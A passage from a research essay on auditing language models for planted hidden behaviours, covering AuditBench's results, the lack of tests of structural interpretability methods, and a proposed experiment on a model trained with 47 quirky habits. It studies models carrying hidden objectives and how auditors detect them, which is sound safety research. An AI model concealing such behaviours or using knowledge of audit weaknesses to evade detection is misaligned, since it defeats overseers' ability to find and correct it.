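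Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of test in *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Tools that found useful evidence when tested alone didn't always help an automated auditor, and the most effective ones used other language models to write varied prompts for the target. Models were much easier to audit when the experimenters had planted the behaviour using synthetic documents rather than demonstrations. A tool's success on one planted behaviour may therefore be a poor predictor of its success on another.

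### The missing entry

No structural method seems to have been tested in MIB or in any of these audits. In the natural language autoencoder study, for example, the auditor could converse with the target, search its training data, read SAE latents or read the text generated by the autoencoder. Structural methods have passed known-answer tests on simpler networks. The local learning coefficient was checked on deep linear networks, and parameter decomposition on toy models. But nobody seems to have tested whether a structural method can find a planted behaviour in a language model.

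The model with 47 trained habits would suit this kind of test. Training it to stop adding chocolate to recipes should weaken the other 46 habits if they all depend on a single objective, and leave them about as strong if they are separate. As a control, the experimenter could use the same amount of training to remove an unrelated habit of similar strength. An auditor would first have to find a few of the habits, but talking to the model is often enough for that.
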